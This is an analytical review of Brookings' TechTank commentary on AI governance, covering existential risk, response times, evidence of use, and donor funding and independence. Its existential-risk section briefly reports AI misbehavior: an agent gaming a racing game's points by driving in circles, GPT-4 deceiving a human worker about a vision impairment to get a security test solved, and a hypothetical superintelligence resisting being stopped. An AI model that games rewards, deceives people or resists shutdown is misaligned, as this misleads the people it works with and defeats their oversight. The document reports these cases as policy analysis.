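Kerry has mostly asked how countries can govern AI together. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argued against a single global regulator. OpenAI's Sam Altman and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had both suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs.

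Kerry and his coauthors preferred a network of governments, standards bodies and expert groups. They argued that AI changes quickly and has too many uses for one institution to understand, and that different problems need different coalitions. Rules for military AI, for instance, depend on the United States and China, while access to AI for development depends on banks, charities and poorer countries. Some groups would duplicate each other's work, but that would let countries compare approaches and would protect against the failure of any one group.

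Their model was the internet, which has no central governing body. They acknowledged that the internet was also a warning, because its open design helped harmful information spread and engineers had to add security and privacy later.

The case for a network is strongest for testing and research, where several teams may find faults that one would miss. It is weaker for preventing a catastrophe, because Wheeler and Levin's point about the weakest company also applies to countries. If one country allows the release of a model that can help people make biological weapons, careful testing elsewhere won't undo the damage.

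National evaluators already have a network of the kind Kerry described. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 to compare evaluation methods and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

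China is not on the list. Kerry and his coauthors had predicted that like-minded countries would cooperate most closely and that broader groups would agree on less. He and four colleagues wrote about the same problem in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (August 2026). The Broadband Breakfast panelists, by contrast, thought the lack of good evaluations was a bigger obstacle to global rules than geopolitics.

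In October, TechTank ran Kerry's post on how countries evaluate AI models and Signé and Yee Amezaga's *Shaping global governance of AI agents*. The latter described how agents strain existing forms of governance and what practical oversight should look like.

### Existential risk

In July 2025, MacCarthy was skeptical that existential risk deserved much attention yet. In Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), he accepted that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, could be dangerous. Developers might describe its goal badly, and it might then resist anyone who tried to stop it. As examples of smaller failures, he cited an AI agent that learned to collect points in a racing game by driving in circles instead of finishing, and GPT-4, which pretended to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would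 solve a security test for it.

He disagreed about the timing. He wrote that progress seemed to be slowing and that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence. Superintelligence would then require AI that could improve itself, and he saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician. He concluded that there was "plenty of time" to solve the problem and that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms.

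Some evidence of this appeared within a year. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude had completed, with minimal human input, an AI research experiment on reducing the risks of large language models, according to SiliconANGLE. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both using AI to automate parts of model development. Neither fact shows how AI compares with a human technician, but together they make MacCarthy's claim that there was "not a shred" of evidence out of date.

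None of this is AI that improves itself without people. As of September 2026, no lab had announced a working system of that kind, according to SiliconANGLE. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said that month that he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about superintelligence. He also said that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. MacCarthy's description of the danger has therefore held up better than his estimate of how much time there was to deal with it.

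MacCarthy's own position had changed by July 2026, when he and Beier put loss of control on their short list of risks to regulate. The change wasn't a complete reversal, because he had written in 2025 that safety measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence, and loss of control includes accidents much smaller than human extinction. But he had earlier advised policymakers to concentrate on other problems, and the 2026 commentary doesn't explain why he was now asking Congress for licensing and criminal penalties.

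The subject reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS. That month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) is about that proposal.

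In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler assessed efforts to regulate frontier AI and argued for making sure that AI labs act in the public interest. West discussed current safety proposals with Wheeler and the Brookings scholar William Galston in *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, an episode of the TechTank podcast. In *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), an episode of a different Brookings podcast, Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan considered MacCarthy's earlier question of whether fear of extinction was drawing attention away from immediate threats.

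TechTank's 19-author roundtable, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*, followed on September 23. The title leaves both questions open, but Brookings' one-line description is less neutral, referring to the regulatory actions that "are necessary".

Wheeler soon found a new example of self-regulation in President Trump's agreement with the AI companies. In a TechTank post on October 6, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objected that the companies remained free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He and Levin had made a similar complaint about voluntary codes in 2024. A regulator can't enforce a moral obligation, and a company that decides what its overseers may examine can leave out anything it doesn't want them to see.

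## How fast does it respond, who uses it, and how independent is it?

### Response times

TechTank published Wheeler's post on President Trump's AI pact a week after the signing. Trump signed the pact on September 29 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the blog's index dates the post October 6. Other responses to AI events that year took two weeks or more.

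| Event in 2026 | Response | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI pact, September 29 | Wheeler's TechTank post, October 6 | 7 |
| G7 lunch with AI executives, June 17 | Wheeler's commentary, July 1 | 14 |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 8 | TechTank podcast episode, September 22 | 14 |
| Coxon's resignation, September 8 | Roundtable by 19 contributors, September 23 | 15 |
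| UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, July 6 | Commentary on the US-China divide, August 11 | 36 |
| G7 lunch, June 17 | Beier and MacCarthy's commentary, July 29 | 42 |

The date of Coxon's announcement comes from AP's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Wheeler's commentary on self-regulation and the podcast episode were both online by September 22, before the roundtable responded to the debate that followed the announcement. Collecting the roundtable's 19 contributions presumably took some of the time before it was published. The table includes only events that drew a response, so it doesn't show how many others the authors didn't respond to.

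Two weeks is slow for journalism. Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) covered the alarm inside the industry for TIME a week after Coxon resigned. Other think tanks are a fairer comparison, and by that standard TechTank's speed was ordinary, at least on this one event. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) appeared three days after the White House pact and argued, much as Wheeler did, that voluntary rules would need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind them. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, appeared after 14 days and was more favorable to the pact.

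The pace was similar in 2020. Baer's commentary on that July's antitrust hearing appeared within 13 days, judging by its entry in *Brookings Institution*, the Benton Institute's running list of Brookings articles.

The center's longer reports take much more time. Kerry needed about a week to compare the rival privacy bills of 2019, but his joint report proposing a compromise didn't follow until 2020. In 2025, Kerry and colleagues proposed a network for governing AI after surveying national strategies, voluntary codes, European legislation, the government safety institutes and a 2024 Council of Europe treaty.

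A short commentary can reach officials while they are still deciding. When Wheeler advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer of a standards body, the offer was two weeks old. A report published a year later might have come after the offer was accepted or forgotten. But writing quickly gives authors less time to develop and check their proposals. Wheeler gets a fact wrong about one of his two main precedents. He writes that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, but central bank governors from a larger group of countries, the G10, set it up in 1974. A slower review would probably have caught the error, which weakens his claim that the G7 has built such a body before but doesn't ruin his argument.

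### Evidence of use

The clearest evidence that officials encounter this work is Turner Lee's testimony to a House subcommittee on September 17, 2025. Its footnotes cite at least four Brookings articles, including two she had co-written that summer. One, from June, was about cuts to federal research funding. The other was a short commentary on immigration policy, published in July, about eight weeks before the hearing. She cited it for the finding that first- or second-generation immigrants founded or co-founded 77% of the top American AI companies.

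The testimony shows that writing commentary helps a scholar prepare for a hearing, but Turner Lee was citing herself, so it isn't evidence that anyone in Congress relied on the articles. Her testimony also came too late to influence the decision closest to her argument. She criticized a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had already voted down on July 1. One hearing is a small sample, and a proper count of citations would cover other hearings, committee reports, agency filings, court papers and academic journals.

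Other organizations also share the work. The Benton Institute, which follows communications policy, listed seven Brookings technology items between August 6 and August 27, 2020. They included the launch of the TechTank podcast, one of its first episodes, and articles on Zoom, online criminal courts and the regulation of Facebook and Google. The listings show that a specialist editor found the work useful that month, but they don't show how many people read it.

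In 2026, an observatory at the Universidad de las Américas Puebla in Mexico summarized Wheeler's Brookings commentary on the G7. It cited Wheeler properly at the end, but in the text it attributed his argument to the institution ("Brookings argues"). Readers evidently don't always notice that Brookings says it takes no positions.

Journalists mostly quote TechTank's authors rather than its posts. On its Brookings page, CTI notes that West spoke to NPR about data centers and the midterm elections, that CNBC quoted Kerry on technology executives at the G7, and that Turner Lee talked to the New York Times about rural data centers. CTI chose these examples to promote its scholars. They show that reporters value the scholars' expertise, but a reporter may call Kerry because he once ran the Commerce Department rather than because of anything he wrote for TechTank.

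Brookings doesn't appear to publish readership figures for the blog, so there is no sound basis for ranking it against similar blogs.

Influence on a decision is harder to establish than use. Officials would have to adopt something specific, with some sign that they got it from the author. Kerry's "grand bargain" on privacy comes closest, because the 2022 House bill resembled it. But legislators could have reached the same compromise without him, and the bill failed. In the Google search case, the judge chose an arrangement that MacCarthy had warned against.

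A future AI law would raise the same difficulty. If Congress replaced the White House pact with binding rules, Wheeler could say he had called for them, but so could the Atlantic Council, which called for them four days before his post.

### Who pays

Many of the companies that TechTank's authors write about give money to Brookings. Brookings has published lists of its donors since 1983, and it doesn't let companies or governments give anonymously. The lists put each donor in a band instead of stating an exact amount. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) covers July 2024 to June 2025 and includes these technology and telecommunications donors:

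| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $500,000–$999,999 |
| Meta | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Microsoft, Qualcomm, Comcast NBCUniversal | $100,000–$249,999 each |
| Charter, T-Mobile | $50,000–$99,999 each |
| NCTA, the cable industry's trade association | $25,000–$49,999 |

Wheeler once ran NCTA. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the donor list. However, Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and Amazon each gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025, according to a later list that Brookings (2026) prepared to comply with House rules.

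These sums are small for Brookings as a whole. The eight donors in the table gave between about $1.2 million and $2.5 million in total, equal to between 1% and 2.5% of what Brookings spent in 2023 (nearly $99 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Brookings Institution*). But the lists don't show how much of the money goes to CTI, which could depend on technology companies far more than the rest of Brookings does.

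### What readers learn about donors

Wheeler's July 1 Brookings commentary ends with a note describing Google and Meta as "general, unrestricted donors", meaning they didn't tie their gifts to a particular project. The note also says that donations did not influence the findings. Other commentaries carry the same note but list different companies. Beier and MacCarthy's lists only Google, and Baer and Wheeler's critique of the national AI framework lists Google, Amazon and Meta.

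The most likely explanation is that Brookings discloses only the donors that an article mentions. Wheeler's July commentary refers to executives from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Google is the only one of the three donors that Beier and MacCarthy mention. If so, the notes leave out donors that a proposal would affect but the article doesn't name. Beier and MacCarthy want licenses for all frontier AI, which would affect Meta and Amazon as well as Google. The *Honor Roll* also lists Fathom, in the same band as Meta. This is presumably the group that campaigns for independent organizations to verify AI, and a law requiring independent audits would advance its cause. Readers can find all these donors in the donor lists, but few are likely to check.

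Readers may also be unable to judge whether an outside contributor has a conflict of interest. Beier, for example, doesn't work for Brookings, and his byline lists him as managing director of Bay City Capital but doesn't include what the firm invests in or whether an AI law would affect it. This omission isn't evidence of a conflict. Brookings uses its *Acknowledgement and Disclosure Form* (2025) to ask contributors like him whether anyone else paid for the work. It then decides at its own discretion whether there is a conflict and what to tell the public.

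### The rules on independence

Under Brookings' published policy, scholars have the final word on their research, and staff may not lobby or promote a donor's interests. Its *Donor guidelines* require an internal review of every source of money, prohibit proprietary research, and commit the institution to defending scholars when funders dislike their findings.

Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) covers scholars' own finances. Employees and resident affiliates need written approval to hold a "Material Interest" in an outside party that directly funds their work or could otherwise create a conflict. The first condition probably wouldn't cover a company that gives to Brookings in general, so whether a scholar needs approval in that case depends largely on how strictly officials apply the second. The restriction doesn't mention nonresident fellows, such as MacCarthy, although Brookings'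 conflict policies as a whole apply to them.

The most serious criticism of Brookings is about how it has dealt with donors in practice. In 2016, the New York Times published an investigation of think tanks and their corporate donors by Eric Lipton and Brooke Williams. They used internal memos and emails, and Brookings was their main target, according to Truthdig's *Are Think Tanks as Independent as We Think?* They reported that think tanks had discussed likely conclusions with donors before finishing the research, and had shared drafts with donors whose opinions then helped shape the final reports.

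Their evidence against Brookings is ten years old and concerns its Metropolitan Policy Program, which is separate from the program that includes CTI. It shows that a general promise of independence isn't proof of independence, but not that a donor has ever seen a draft TechTank post.

Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Transparency* (2021) described growing scrutiny of reports, op-eds and testimony that appeared to benefit a think tank's funders without disclosing the connection. Brookings does better, since its commentaries at least name some donors. There has been a similar dispute about money from foreign governments. In The New Republic's *Brookings President*, the president of Brookings at the time defended taking such money but wrote that think tanks must never act as lobbyists or "advocates-for-hire".

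Brookings officials have said that corporate donors have no say in the outcome of research. Their reply appears in a newspaper report on the institution's donors, and News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, keeps a copy. The report also quotes Ed Kutler, a partner at a lobbying firm, as saying that a company that supports a think tank "can buy attention, but not a point of view or an outcome."

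### Do donors affect what the authors write?

If Kutler is right, donors' money would mostly affect which subjects get attention, so the conclusions of published articles are a poor place to look for donors' influence. Those conclusions are still the best evidence in TechTank's favor, because its regular authors have repeatedly called for binding rules on companies that give to Brookings. Wheeler's October post attacked a pact that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had helped to shape. Gold (2026) reported Zuckerberg's role in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, which Semafor published the day after the signing.

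Google is missing from the donor list for the year to June 2025, and Google.org gave at least half a million dollars in the following six months. Baer and Wheeler criticized the remedies against Google as weak in 2025 and again in September 2026. The comparison is rough, but the gift evidently didn't stop their criticism.

There are reasons not to make too much of this. A call for binding rules doesn't always go against a company's interests, because a large company may prefer one demanding law to dozens of different ones. An author might also drop a criticism or choose a safer subject without any donor asking, and there would be no record of it. Baer and Wheeler were less likely to feel such pressure than a junior researcher whose next contract depends on the center's budget, because both had finished long careers in government and business before they criticized Google at Brookings.
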